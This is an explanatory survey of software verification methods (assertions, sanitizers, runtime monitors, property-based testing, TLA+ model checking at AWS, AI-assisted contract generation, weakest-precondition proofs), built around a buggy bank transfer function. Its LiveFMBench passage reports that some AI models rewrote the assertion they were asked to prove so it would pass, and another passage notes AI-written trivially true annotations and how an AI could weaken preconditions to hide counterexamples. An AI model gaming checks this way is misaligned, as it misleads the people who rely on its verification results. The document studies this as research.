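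Models do much worse when they have to work out from code which properties matter. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru et al., 2026) contains 884 tasks in which an agent receives a Python program and must produce a Lean version with tests, theorems and proofs. In the main evaluation, on 176 Lean files, every file from Codex (with GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6) was well-formed. But on average Codex proved only 24% of its own theorems, and Claude Code only 11%. Their theorems scored about 0.1 out of 1 for similarity to those that human curators had chosen, and no system scored above 0.156.

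The combined score is the cube root of the product of these three results, so one weak result pulls it down. For Codex it is ∛(1.00 × 0.237 × 0.102), or 0.29. Miranda and colleagues conclude that stating theorems is at least as severe a bottleneck as proving them, but this is disputed. A low similarity score is weak evidence of a bad specification, because a program has many true properties and the agents did not know which ones the curators had picked. In addition, an AI model did the scoring, and the researchers did not calibrate it directly against human ratings.

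LiveFMBench sets a narrower task, in which the model receives a C program that already contains an assertion and must add the contracts and loop invariants that a tool needs to prove the assertion. Xu and colleagues tested open models in 15 configurations on 630 programs, 360 of which they collected in 2025 so that models were less likely to have seen them in training. Some models changed the assertion instead of proving it. For example, one model rewrote an assertion that every item in an array was 0 so that it also allowed 1. When the researchers rejected answers that altered the code or the assertion, success rates fell by about a fifth. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model on the newer programs, then solved 16% of them at the first attempt and 47.5% within 32 attempts.

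Judging AI-written specifications by how often proofs succeed also rewards specifications that require very little of the program. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) found that some AI-written annotations were trivially true, so they were easy to prove but did not help show that the program was correct.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

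Chechik and colleagues held their seminar in September 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed described an experiment there in which people and AI agents designed search-and-rescue drones. The agents wrote well-formed documents, which Castillo-Effen calls "specifictions", but settled on details too early and let the meaning of terms drift.

The seminar's working group on language models wanted AI to propose and explain specifications, and people to choose between them. It strongly rejected using language models for the verification itself. It also warned of bias when one model writes both the code and the specification, and suggested cross-checking with different models. If a model treats `amount` as pounds when it is in pence, it may make the same mistake in both, and the proof will succeed. Another group at the seminar was less wary of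 AI judges and listed them as promising for tasks that have no conventional way to check the answer.

Participants who discussed quality said that their field has no shared definition of a good specification, and that few engineers learn how to validate one. A group on domain modelling, which means describing the part of the world that the software deals with, thought using AI for this was a bad idea for non-experts, who cannot judge the output, but a good idea for experts, because AI can raise unusual cases they might overlook. A payments expert could say, for instance, whether a bank should refuse a self-transfer or accept it and change nothing. The repaired contract for `transfer` assumes the latter.

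## Checking properties while the program runs

The simplest way to use a contract is to have the program evaluate it during each run. Here is the faulty `transfer` with one assertion for its precondition and another for the rule that the total must not change:

```
transfer(from, to, amount)
    assert 0 < amount and amount <= balance[from]
    before := Sum(balance)
    a := balance[from]
    b := balance[to]
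    balance[from] := a - amount
    balance[to]   := b + amount
    assert Sum(balance) = before
```

Suppose the bank's two accounts hold 100 and 50, and the first customer sends 30 to their own account. The first assertion passes. The second compares 180 with 150 and fails. The assertions give no warning of the bug until somebody makes a self-transfer, whether in testing or in a theft. When the second assertion fails, the function has already written 130 to the account, so the bank's software must undo the write as well as report the failure. The line `assert from != to` would fail before any write, but it would forbid self-transfers.

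A bank with a million accounts would not want to add up every balance twice per transfer. Comparing `balance[from] + balance[to]` at the start and at the end is much faster. A self-transfer counts the same account twice, so this sum goes from 200 to 260 and the assertion still fails. However, this check would not detect a change to a third account.

An assertion can also repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. A programmer might check each write immediately after making it:

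```
balance[from] := a - amount
assert balance[from] = a - amount
balance[to]   := b + amount
assert balance[to] = b + amount
```

In the self-transfer, the first assertion compares 70 with 70 and the second compares 130 with 130, so both pass. If the first assertion were at the end of the function, it would compare 130 with 70 and fail.

### Contracts in everyday code

An Eiffel programmer writes contracts as preconditions after `require`, postconditions after `ensure` and invariants after `invariant`, and the program can evaluate all of them as it runs. A failed precondition points to a bug in the caller, and a failed postcondition points to a bug in the routine. A routine may break an invariant while it works, provided the invariant holds again when the routine ends. Java programmers can write contracts in JML, and C# programmers can use the Code Contracts library. In February 2025 the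 C++ standards committee voted contracts into the draft of its next standard.

*Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) examined what programmers write when they have these tools. It covered 21 open-source projects in Eiffel, C# and Java, each with at least 30 revisions and contracts on at least 5% of its elements. In 14 of the projects, at least 35% of the public routines had a precondition or a postcondition. Most contracts were simple. Between 80% and 96% of preconditions in C#, and between 88% and 100% in Java, included a check that a reference was not null, meaning that it pointed to something. Preconditions and postconditions hardly ever covered every item in a collection, and those in the C# projects practically never referred to a value from before the call. The contract for `transfer` needs both, since "no balance is negative" covers every account and "the total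 is what it was before" refers to an earlier value. Real programs may contain many contracts and still lack the one that would catch a bug like this.

The study also found that programmers changed a routine's code much more often than its contract. This counters the common complaint that specifications go out of date, at least for contracts checked at run time, because an outdated one soon causes a failure. But the projects were not typical, since several of their developers advocated formal specification and one project came from the researchers' own group. Among Java projects in general, *ASSERTIFY* (2024) found assertions in the production code of only about 2.5% of some 38,000 repositories, though it advises caution about the figure.

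### Sanitizers

A sanitizer checks generic properties, so the programmer does not have to write any assertions. AddressSanitizer looks for memory errors in C and C++ by having the compiler insert a check before each read or write. The check looks in a table that records which bytes the program may use. The tool leaves forbidden gaps around every array and keeps released memory off limits for a while. If `transfer` reads just past the end of `balance`, it hits a gap and the program stops with a report. A read far beyond the end can skip the gap and land inside another array, where the tool misses it.

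AddressSanitizer slowed programs by an average of 73% in measurements that Google's engineers presented in 2012. ThreadSanitizer, which looks for two threads using the same data without coordination, typically makes a program 5 to 15 times slower, according to its documentation. Because of these slowdowns, developers mostly use sanitizers during testing. ThreadSanitizer could catch the overlapping transfers that create money, if they occur while it is running. Neither tool would report the self-transfer, which uses memory correctly and needs only one thread.

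### Turning a formula into a monitor

Some properties concern the order of events, so an assertion at a single point in the code cannot easily express them. For example, a bank may require that nobody withdraws money from an account after it closes. In temporal logic, this is `G (close -> G not withdraw)`. A runtime monitor for it needs three states:

```
open    -- close    -->  closed
closed  -- withdraw -->  violated
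(any other event leaves the state as it is)
```

Suppose the log for one account is deposit, withdraw, close, deposit, withdraw. The monitor starts in `open` and stays there for the first two events. The third event moves it to `closed`. The second deposit changes nothing, since the rule does not apply to deposits, and the last withdrawal moves the monitor to `violated`. It stays there because no later event can undo the violation. The monitor needs the events but not the code, so it could also check a component such as a neural network.

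Tools can build the machine from the formula. The usual construction, which *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) outlines, has four steps:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite runs that satisfy it, and translate the formula's negation into a second automaton.
2. In each automaton, remove the states from which no accepted run can continue.
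3. Feed the events to both, keeping track of every state that each could be in. If the first automaton has no state left, the verdict is "false". If the second has none left, the verdict is "true". Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive".
4. Combine the two into one machine that is in a single state at any time.

In the worst case, each automaton is exponentially larger than the formula, and the monitor is exponentially larger than the automata, according to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025). But the rule about closed accounts needs only the three states above.

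An alternative called formula progression avoids building the whole machine in advance. After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy. When the account closes, the monitor adds the requirement `G not withdraw` to the original formula. If a withdrawal follows, the formula becomes "false". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves that the technique is sound and complete, so it gives a verdict exactly when the events so far determine whether the run satisfies the formula.

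The bank needs a separate monitor for every account, which could make monitoring slow. JavaMOP, a tool that generates monitors for Java programs, creates one for each object or group of related objects. In tests that Chen and Roşu published in 2007, some programs needed millions of monitors, but fewer than 8% of the experiments showed a slowdown of more than 10%. The slowdown depends mainly on how often the monitored events occur. Closing an account is rare, for instance, whereas AddressSanitizer has to check nearly every use of memory.

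### What a finite run can settle

A monitor gives its verdict based on only the beginning of a run, called a prefix. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) sets out the standard terms from earlier work. A prefix is bad if no continuation can satisfy the property, good if every continuation satisfies it, and ugly if no further events could lead to a verdict. Some prefixes are none of these, because a verdict has not been reached but is still possible.

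| Requirement | Can a monitor report a violation? | Can it confirm success? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody withdraws money after the account closes | Yes, at the withdrawal | No, the next event might be a withdrawal |
| The owner passes an identity check, and nobody withdraws money before then | Yes, at an early withdrawal | Yes, when the owner passes |
| The bank eventually answers one particular request | No, the answer might still come | Yes, when the bank answers |
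| The bank eventually answers every request | No | No |
| The bank answers every request within five seconds | Yes, once five seconds have passed | No |

The third and fourth requirements are liveness properties. Any finite log can be continued in a way that satisfies such a property, so the property has no bad prefixes and a monitor can never report a violation. A monitor can sometimes confirm a liveness property, as in the third row. In the fourth row, every finite log is an ugly prefix, meaning the monitor can neither confirm the property nor report a violation, because a new request may always arrive and an old one may always be answered later.

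A property called "monitorable" can still have runs on which a monitor never reaches a verdict, because researchers define the word differently. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) requires only that some run contain a good or bad prefix. The rule "the first event is a deposit, and the bank eventually answers every request" is monitorable in this sense, because a monitor can reject a run that starts with a withdrawal. But if the run starts with a deposit, the monitor will never reach a verdict. A stricter definition excludes such rules by allowing no ugly prefixes, which are prefixes after which no verdict is possible.

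The usual remedy is to add a deadline, as in the last row. Another is to give provisional verdicts. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a version with four verdicts: true, false, presumably true and presumably false. If the log ends while a customer is still waiting for an answer, the monitor can report "presumably false". That verdict is useful to an operator, but it does not prove that the bank violated the rule.

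### What to leave on, and what to do when a check fails

Many programmers switch assertions off before release. In C, a compiler setting removes them. Python drops them when started with its optimisation option, and Java ignores them unless they are turned on. This is dangerous if the program depends on them. For example, if the code for a money transfer contains `assert withdraw(from, amount)`, switching assertions off skips the withdrawal, so the receiver still gets the money but nothing leaves the sender's account.

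If the first assertion in `transfer`, its precondition, is switched off, an attacker can take 30 from an account that holds 50 by transferring −30 to it. The other checks would not detect this even if they were still on, because the total does not change and no balance becomes negative. Checks on data from outsiders must stay on, so they belong in ordinary code that rejects the request.

When to run a check inside the program depends on how much it slows the program and how much harm a wrong state could do. The bank could compare two balances on every transfer, add up all the accounts once a night, and use a sanitizer only in testing. The nightly check would find missing or extra money hours late, but it would also find errors no assertion in `transfer` covers, such as an employee altering a balance by hand. It would have to run while no transfer was under way, or it might report money as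 missing when it had left one account but not yet reached the other.

The software also needs a way to respond when a check fails. It could cancel one transfer and undo its writes, freeze all transfers while still showing customers their balances, or just log the failure and continue. The draft C++ standard lets whoever builds the program choose whether it ignores a contract, reports a violation and continues, reports it and stops, or stops immediately.

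Linux developers have also argued about whether a failed assertion should halt the system. The kernel, the core of the operating system, has assertions named `BUG` that halt the whole machine and others named `WARN` that by default only print a warning. The case for `BUG` is that a kernel in an unknown state may do more damage by continuing than by halting. Official guidance requires a good justification for using it, such as major internal corruption with no way to continue. Ruohonen (2024), in *A Time Series Analysis of Assertions in the Linux Kernel*, counted both kinds in 74 releases. The use of `WARN` grew roughly in step with the code in most parts of the kernel, while the use of `BUG` fell only slightly.

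The case against halting when an assertion fails is that anyone who can trigger the failure can halt the machine. Ruohonen notes that assertions often cause the kernel crashes that fuzzing tools trigger. Servers have the same weakness. In 2015 the maintainers of BIND, software that many organisations use to look up internet addresses, reported that a single specially made query could make an assertion fail and shut the server down. The shutdown kept BIND from continuing in a wrong state, but it also let an outsider cut off every user.

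### NASA's rule on assertion density

In *Power of Ten* (2006), Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) set out ten rules for safety-critical C code. The fifth requires an average of at least two assertions per function. Each assertion must test for a condition that should never occur and must have no side effects. When one fails, the program must take an explicit recovery action, such as returning an error to the caller. Because the assertions have no side effects, developers may turn some of them off after testing if speed is critical.

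Programmers could meet the quota by writing `assert true` twice in every function, so the rule excludes any assertion that a tool can prove will never fail. This prevents the most obvious padding, but it also excludes useful assertions once a tool can prove them. A team that verifies its code would therefore need a different measure. JPL later based its own C coding standard partly on the ten rules and on MISRA-C, a guideline that began in the car industry.

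### Do assertions reduce bugs?

Holzmann writes that the chance of catching defects rises significantly with assertion density, but cites no study. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball (2006), in *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality*, tested this on two Microsoft components whose developers used assertions systematically. Files with more assertions per line had significantly fewer faults per line. Ganssle, in *The Use Of Assertions*, reports that the study covered two releases of each component, ranging from 100,000 to more than a third of a million lines. He estimates by eye from the published plot that fault rates are much higher below about 10 to 25 assertions per thousand lines. Holzmann limits functions to about 60 lines, so two assertions per function means at least 33 per thousand lines, above that range.

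The assertions themselves may not have caused the gap in quality. Ganssle reports that, in the same study, they detected only 6% to 14% of the bugs found after release. Ganssle finds this hard to reconcile with such a large gap, and suggests that careful use of assertions may be a sign of better practices overall. Chang reports in *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*, an article from Microsoft's research division, that the engineers who used assertions productively tended to be well trained and experienced. Such engineers might have written files with fewer bugs even without assertions.

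Larger studies find a much weaker link. For *Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues took the 100 most popular C and C++ projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and studied the 69 in which developers had added at least ten assertions. These projects contained 35 million lines, and 4.6% of their methods (functions) had an assertion. The researchers counted a method as having had a bug if somebody changed it in an update whose description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error". They then fitted a statistical model to 909,421 methods and other code blocks, allowing for the lines added and the number of developers.

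The model's coefficient for assertions is −0.079, so each additional assertion goes with about 8% lower odds that a method ever had a bug (e^−0.079 ≈ 0.92). But each additional developer multiplies the odds by about 2.5. According to the paper's figures, the number of developers accounts for 8.6% of the variation and assertions for 0.08%, although the text gives 1% for assertions. Among methods with at least one bug and one assertion, more assertions made almost no difference, except where many developers had worked on the method. Casalnuovo and colleagues suggest that assertions may help the developers of those methods communicate.

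They also found evidence of the problem that Chang describes. Developers who added assertions to a method tended to have made more of the earlier changes to it than those who did not. The model accounts for how many people worked on a method, but not for how well they knew it. Some assertions were also added because of a bug, which makes assertions look less effective than they are. In 48 of 96 bug fixes that the researchers examined by hand, developers had added assertions to support the fix.

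Kochhar and Lo (2017), in *Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects*, repeated the analysis on 185 Java projects and found an even smaller effect. They report that the first assertion in a method is associated with 3.2% fewer bugs and each further one with 1.3% fewer. But the 3.2% figure comes from the part of their model that compares methods that have had a bug with methods that have not, so it is the reduction in the odds of ever having a bug for each assertion, not just the first. Counsell, Hall and colleagues, in *Assert Use and Defectiveness in Industrial Code*, found no clear link in two telecom systems. In one, 8.7% of methods were defective whether or not they contained assertions. But they studied test code, where an assertion states the expected result of a test, so their finding is weak evidence about assertions in a running product.

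Only an experiment can separate the effect of assertions from the effect of the people who write them. *Two controlled Experiments concerning the Usefulness of Assertions* (Müller, Typke and Hagner, 2002) found that programs written with assertions were slightly more reliable. In one experiment, programmers who used assertions took less time to extend existing software but slightly more time to write new code. In the other, assertions tended to increase the work. The participants were graduate students, and Casalnuovo and colleagues point out that the experiments were too small to support general conclusions.

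There is better evidence that assertions detect bugs that already exist. Casalnuovo and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted errors in Java programs. Java's built-in checks caught 11% of them, and assertions written in JML caught a further 53%. In another experiment with planted errors, adding more assertions helped to locate faults only up to a point, and the quality of the assertions mattered more than their number. The Microsoft researchers doubted that managers could get the benefit by making assertions compulsory, and thought developers needed a culture of using them.

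## Searching for violations with generated tests and model checking

To find the self-transfer bug before a customer triggers it, a team has to produce a run that exposes it. Property-based testing runs the code on many generated inputs. Model checking tries every possible run within stated limits, either on a model of the design or on the code.

### Property-based testing

For a property-based test, the programmer writes a generator, which produces random inputs, and a property, which must hold for every input. A test for `transfer` could be:

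```
generate   balance: a list of whole numbers from 1 up
           from, to: two positions in the list
           amount: a number from 1 to balance[from]
check      before := Sum(balance)
           transfer(from, to, amount)
           Sum(balance) = before
```

The generator determines which bugs the test is likely to find. For this property, a few accounts make a better test than a realistic number. If the generator picks `from` and `to` independently among n accounts, one transfer in n is a self-transfer on average, and the chance of at least one in k transfers is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k. With 1,000 accounts, that chance is about 9.5% after 100 transfers, and it takes about 3,000 transfers to reach 95%. With three accounts, the chance is already 98% after ten transfers, and a self-transfer is practically certain after 100.

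The generator also has to produce inputs that satisfy the precondition. If it picked random 32-bit amounts and discarded those larger than the account balance, a balance of 100 would leave only about one amount in 43 million, and the test would hardly ever call `transfer`.

When an input makes a test fail, the tool simplifies the input so that the programmer can easily see the cause. This is called shrinking. Suppose the test fails on accounts holding 812, 40 and 377 when the second account sends 23 to itself. The tool removes an account or lowers a number, reruns the test, and keeps the change if the test still fails. Repeating this may leave a single account that holds 1, sends 1 to itself and then holds 2.

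*Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) draws on 30 interviews with developers at Jane Street, a trading firm that uses property-based testing heavily. In ten interviews, developers said the method had found bugs that other methods missed, and in 16 they said that writing specifications slowed them down. The most common kind of property, mentioned in 17 interviews, compared the code with a second implementation. These figures come mostly from satisfied users, since the researchers looked for critics of the method and found only two.

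A passing test is hard to interpret. One developer told Goldstein and colleagues about a bug in published code that the tests had missed because the generator never produced the relevant case. In 11 interviews, developers admitted not thinking hard enough about whether their tests were effective. Others used mutation testing, planting bugs themselves to see whether their tests caught them. A bank could do the same by running its tests on the original, faulty `transfer`.

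AI agents can now write such tests cheaply. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the Python-testing agent described earlier at $5.56 per bug report and $9.93 per real bug. The second figure assumes that 56% of all reports were right, the rate in a sample the researchers reviewed. They drew that sample from the 80% of reports that an AI model had scored highest, so the rate across all reports is probably lower and the cost per real bug higher. A stricter scoring scheme worked well as a filter, since 18 of the 21 reports with full marks described real bugs.

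Fuzzing also runs code on generated inputs, but developers typically use it to look for crashes in whole systems and let it run for much longer. At Jane Street, property-based tests had between 50 milliseconds and 30 seconds to run, while one forgotten fuzzer ran for a year and a half. Fuzz harnesses, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's input to the code, can also serve as targets for AI-written proofs, which a later section covers.

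### Trying every order of events

Some bugs depend on timing as well as input. Suppose the bank has repaired the self-transfer by swapping the two middle lines of `transfer`. Account A now pays 30 to B and 30 to C at the same moment:

| Step | Transfer to B | Transfer to C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 1 | Reads 100 from A | | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | | Reads 100 from A | 100 | 50 | 20 |
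| 3 | Writes 70 to A | | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 4 | | Writes 70 to A | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 5–6 | Reads 50 from B, writes 80 | | 70 | 80 | 20 |
| 7–8 | | Reads 20 from C, writes 50 | 70 | 80 | 50 |

The total has grown from 170 to 200. Each transfer has four steps, so the steps can interleave in 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 orders. In 40 of them, both transfers read A before either writes to it, and the total grows by 30. An ordinary test may still pass thousands of times, because on a real machine one transfer usually finishes before the other starts.

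A model checker tries all 70 orders. Engineers who use TLA+ can describe the transfer in PlusCal, a notation closer to ordinary code, which a tool translates into TLA+:

```
ReadPayer:       a := balance[from];
WritePayer:      balance[from] := a - 30;
ReadReceiver:    b := balance[to];
WriteReceiver:   balance[to] := b + 30;
```

Each label begins a step that nothing else can interrupt. The property is that the total is 170 once both transfers have finished. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, starts from the initial state, finds every state reachable in one step, and repeats this from each new state until there are no more. If a state violates the property, TLC prints the steps that led to it, much like the table above.

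The labels are the author's claim about how the real system behaves. If the author put all four lines under one label, TLC would try only the two orders in which one transfer finishes before the other starts, and it would find no error. That result would be right only for a bank that locks the accounts during each transfer.

The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of transfers. Three transfers can interleave in 12!/(4!)³ = 34,650 ways, and four in about 63 million. Similar growth in the number of states, called state explosion, is the main obstacle to model checking.

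### Making the search smaller

TLC avoids repeating work by recording the states it has visited. In this example, a state consists of the balances, how far each transfer has progressed, and the values it has read. Different orders often lead to the same state, so the 70 orders for two transfers pass through only 49 distinct states. Adding a third transfer that pays 30 to a fourth account gives 34,650 orders, which pass through 818 distinct states.

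Partial-order reduction skips orders that must give the same result as one already tried. Only one transfer touches B and only the other touches C, so the timing of those steps makes no difference. The order in which the transfers read A also doesn't matter if both read it before either writes. That leaves four cases to try instead of 70: the transfer to B reads and writes A before the other reads it, the transfer to C does so, or both read A before either writes, with one or the other writing last.

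Symmetry reduction merges states that differ only in names. If B and C start with equal balances, a state where only B has received money is equivalent to one where only C has. For three interchangeable transfers, this can cut the number of states by up to a factor of six.

Even so, the author usually has to set bounds, such as three accounts and two transfers. The search then covers every case within those bounds and no others.

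Bounded model checking can be applied directly to code. The tool copies out the body of each loop a fixed number of times and translates the program into a logical formula. For the original, faulty `transfer` and three accounts, the formula says:

```
0 < amount  and  amount <= bal0[from]
bal1 = bal0, but with bal0[from] - amount at position from
bal2 = bal1, but with bal0[to] + amount at position to
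bal2[0] + bal2[1] + bal2[2]  is not  bal0[0] + bal0[1] + bal0[2]
```

The last line is the negation of the property, so any values that satisfy all four lines are a counterexample. A solver can find one with `from` and `to` both 0. If no solution exists, the property holds for every balance and amount in a bank with three accounts, which testing case by case could not establish. The property may still fail in a bank with four accounts.

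A SAT solver accepts only variables that are true or false, so the tool has to represent a 32-bit number as 32 of them and addition as a circuit. An SMT solver can handle numbers and arrays more directly. Both solvers can rule out huge groups of inputs at once instead of trying them one by one.

### Checking designs at Amazon

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, have used TLA+ since 2011. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, list what it found in parts of the storage service S3, the database DynamoDB, the virtual-disk service EBS and an internal lock manager:

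| Component | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3, network algorithm | 804 | Two bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3, redistribution of data | 645 | One bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB, replication | 939 | Three bugs |
| EBS, volume management | 102 | Three bugs |
| Lock manager, data structure | 223 | No bug found, one liveness bug missed |
| Lock manager, replication | 318 | One bug, and a check that an optimisation was safe |

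One of the DynamoDB bugs could lose customers' data. It had survived design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing, and the shortest run that triggered it had 35 steps. Testers had needed months to find a bug in another algorithm. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, the 2015 version of the article, reports that TLC found that bug in seconds and then showed that the team's fix, which had already passed review, did not work. TLC missed the liveness bug in the lock manager because the engineers had not set it to check liveness.

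The engineers who introduced TLA+ at Amazon wrote these accounts, and they had no similar teams working without it to compare against. But anyone on the team can check a 35-step trace for themselves, and a reviewer seems unlikely to have thought of it.

The accounts differ on how hard TLA+ is to learn. Newcombe and colleagues report that engineers got useful results within two to three weeks. A decade later, *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025) reported that many engineers had struggled with it. One likely reason for the difference is that the early users included enthusiasts, some of whom learned it at weekends. AWS now also uses P, a language in which engineers describe a design as state machines that send each other messages. Engineers used P and TLA+ on a protocol for the company's Aurora database and found a safe way to commit a transaction in 1.5 network round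 trips instead of 2. Slides from Amazon Web Services (2023) mention more than 100 TLA+ models in the company's code.

Neither language has solved one important kind of failure. Suppose the bank's server slows briefly, so customers' phones time out and resend their requests. The extra requests slow the server further, and it may stay overloaded long after the original cause is gone. No balance is wrong, and every request may eventually get an answer, so the usual safety and liveness properties can all hold while customers cannot use the bank. AWS engineers study such failures with simulations, but the 2025 article describes the available tools as early, expensive and complex.

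### The gap between the design and the code

AWS engineers who learn about TLA+ usually ask how they can know that the code implements the verified design. The 2015 article answers that "we do not know." For example, the bank's design might lock both accounts during a transfer, but the programmer might forget one of the locks. TLC would still report no errors because it checks only the design.

Comparing the design with what the system does can narrow the gap. In 2023, AWS built PObserve, which takes logs from tests or from the live service and checks whether the P specification allows the behaviour they record. Like any runtime monitor, it covers only the runs that occurred.

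Another way is to write the specification as a simple program and test the real one against it. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, did this for ShardStore, the software that stores S3's data on disks. ShardStore has 44,048 lines of code, and the simple programs, called reference models, have 450. One of them uses a plain lookup table in place of an elaborate structure on disk. A property-based test applies the same random operations to both programs and compares the results. The operations include crashes and disk errors, after which the real program may lose certain data but must never return wrong data.

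These tests and a search through thread orders stopped 16 problems from reaching customers. Five were ordinary functional errors, five involved crashes and six involved concurrency. Two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models, so the comparison can also find errors in the specification. Shrinking the failing tests made some failures much easier to understand. One test shrank from 61 operations, including nine crashes and 226 KiB of written data, to six operations, with one crash and two bytes written.

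The choice of generator mattered at Amazon too. The team biased reads toward keys that earlier operations had written, since random keys would rarely match, and biased data sizes toward the size of a disk page, where bugs are common. Imitating the mix of requests from real customers made no difference. The tests missed one bug because every test used a very large cache, so they hardly ever reached the code that handles data missing from the cache. A human reviewer noticed the bug, and the tests found it once the team made the cache smaller.

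To find concurrency bugs, Bornholt and colleagues used two tools that run the actual code. Loom tries all thread orders, up to a bound, and uses partial-order reduction. It works only for small pieces of code, because even a fairly small test of the whole system has tens of thousands of steps. For larger tests the team built Shuttle, which picks orders at random and can therefore miss bugs. They found no effective automatic way to check crashes and concurrency together, so the tests don't cover bugs that involve both.

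Two specialists in formal methods worked on this for nine months, and a third for three months. The models and checks were about a fifth of the size of the implementation. ShardStore's own engineers have since taken over most of the work. This is easier because the reference models are written in Rust, like ShardStore itself. The team first wrote the models in specialised modelling languages, but switched to Rust after considering who would maintain them.

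### AI models that set up the search

Bounded model checking of code avoids the gap between a design and its implementation, but someone has to state what each function requires from its callers. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) give this job to AI. Their system, BMC-Agent, uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to propose contracts and existing bounded model checkers, mainly CBMC, a checker for C, to check them.

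Suppose a function reads four bytes from memory, and the AI first proposes the precondition that the address is not null. CBMC finds a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes are available. BMC-Agent then checks whether any caller in the program could cause this. If so, the counterexample may be a real bug. Otherwise, the AI strengthens the precondition to "four readable bytes", and CBMC proves the function safe within its bounds. The callers must then meet the new precondition.

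An AI could make any counterexample disappear by strengthening the precondition to exclude it. BMC-Agent therefore uses a solver to check that known callers satisfy the new precondition and that at least one input still meets it. These checks do not cover callers in other programs, which may pass too few bytes.

On 29 Linux driver programs with known errors, CBMC alone found 10 and BMC-Agent with CBMC found 18. On 27 smaller tasks that CBMC could handle whole, the AI made no difference. The researchers also ran BMC-Agent on VibeOS, an operating system written largely with AI, at an estimated cost of 15 cents per function. It reported 43 possible bugs, of which they confirmed 21 by hand. FM-Agent, which reasons with an AI model instead of a solver, reported 120, of which they confirmed 20.

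BMC-Agent was more precise but found a narrower range of bugs. Six of FM-Agent's confirmed bugs were in functions that broke documented rules or did things in the wrong order, such as reporting success after a partial failure. BMC-Agent had no confirmed bugs of this kind. Most of its findings were memory and arithmetic errors, which violate generic properties.

The best evidence for BMC-Agent comes from Linux maintainers, who are outside the project. By 23 November 2026, they had accepted 14 of the 42 fixes that Sun and colleagues proposed based on its findings. The researchers also confirmed 68 defects in 11 other projects, including 32 in U-Boot, a program that starts up computers. They describe their principle as "agents propose, solvers verify", but the results also rely on an AI's judgment. In a test on part of VibeOS, removing the step in which an AI judges whether a counterexample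 is realistic cut confirmed bugs from 11 to one.

AI models can also write the design model from existing code. For the benchmark Model-Bench, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, asked eight open AI models to translate 400 short Python programs into TLA+. They measured how often TLC accepted at least one of three attempts, and what share of the states in a human-corrected reference also appeared in the AI's version. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3, the best of the eight:

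| What the AI received | Accepted by TLC | Matching states |
|---|---|---|
| The program | 61% | 4% |
| The program and two worked examples | 66% | 50% |
| The program rewritten as a state machine, and two worked examples | 56% | 69% |

In the first row, most of the programs yielded a TLA+ model that TLC accepted, but hardly any states matched the reference, so acceptance by TLC is weak evidence that a design model describes the code. Some of the mismatch may be harmless, since a correct model can store its data differently. The eight AI models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so current ones would probably do better. But the programs were single functions without concurrency, and engineers mostly use TLA+ for concurrent systems.

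Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, also found that AI models usually got the syntax right but struggled with the meaning, based on 34 studies published up to April 2026. In one study they describe, the AI writes the code, the design model and a map between the two, so that a person can check which part of the code each part of the model is supposed to represent.

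## Proving that code meets its specification

Deductive verification works on the text of the program instead of on its runs, so it covers any number of accounts. A search of every case with three accounts doesn't show what happens with four. A deductive verification tool calculates what must be true before the code starts for the postcondition to hold at the end, then tries to prove that the precondition guarantees it.

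### Working backwards through `transfer`

Take the original, faulty `transfer`, and suppose for now that the payer and the receiver are different accounts, holding x and y. Afterwards, the two balances should still add up to T, their total at the start, and the payer's balance should not be negative. The calculation begins with this postcondition, at the bottom, and moves up one line of code at a time. At each line it applies Hoare's assignment rule, replacing the variable that the line changes with its new value:

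```
                      x + y = T           and  amount <= x
a := x
                      a + y = T           and  amount <= a
b := y
                      a + b = T           and  amount <= a
x := a - amount
                      x + b + amount = T  and  0 <= x
y := b + amount
                      x + y = T           and  0 <= x
```

At the line `x := a - amount`, for example, the sum becomes (a − amount) + b + amount, which simplifies to a + b. The condition 0 <= x becomes 0 <= a − amount, which is the same as amount <= a.

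Edsger Dijkstra, who introduced this style of calculation in the 1970s, called the top line the weakest precondition, meaning the least that must be true before the code runs. The contract already requires `amount <= balance[from]`, and T is defined as the starting total, so the proof is complete.

The calculation did not use the other half of the precondition, `0 < amount`, but the receiver's balance depends on it. The requirement that this balance not be negative becomes `0 <= y + amount`, which is false if the receiver holds 50 and the amount is −80.

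### When two names mean the same account

For an array, the assignment rule must account for the possibility that two indices are equal. After `balance[i] := v`, position j holds v if j equals i, and its old value otherwise. If S is the sum of all balances at the start, the total after the faulty `transfer` is S when the accounts differ and S + amount when they are the same. The weakest precondition for an unchanged total is therefore "the accounts differ, or the amount is 0". The contract rules out an amount of 0 but allows the accounts to be the same, so the proof fails.

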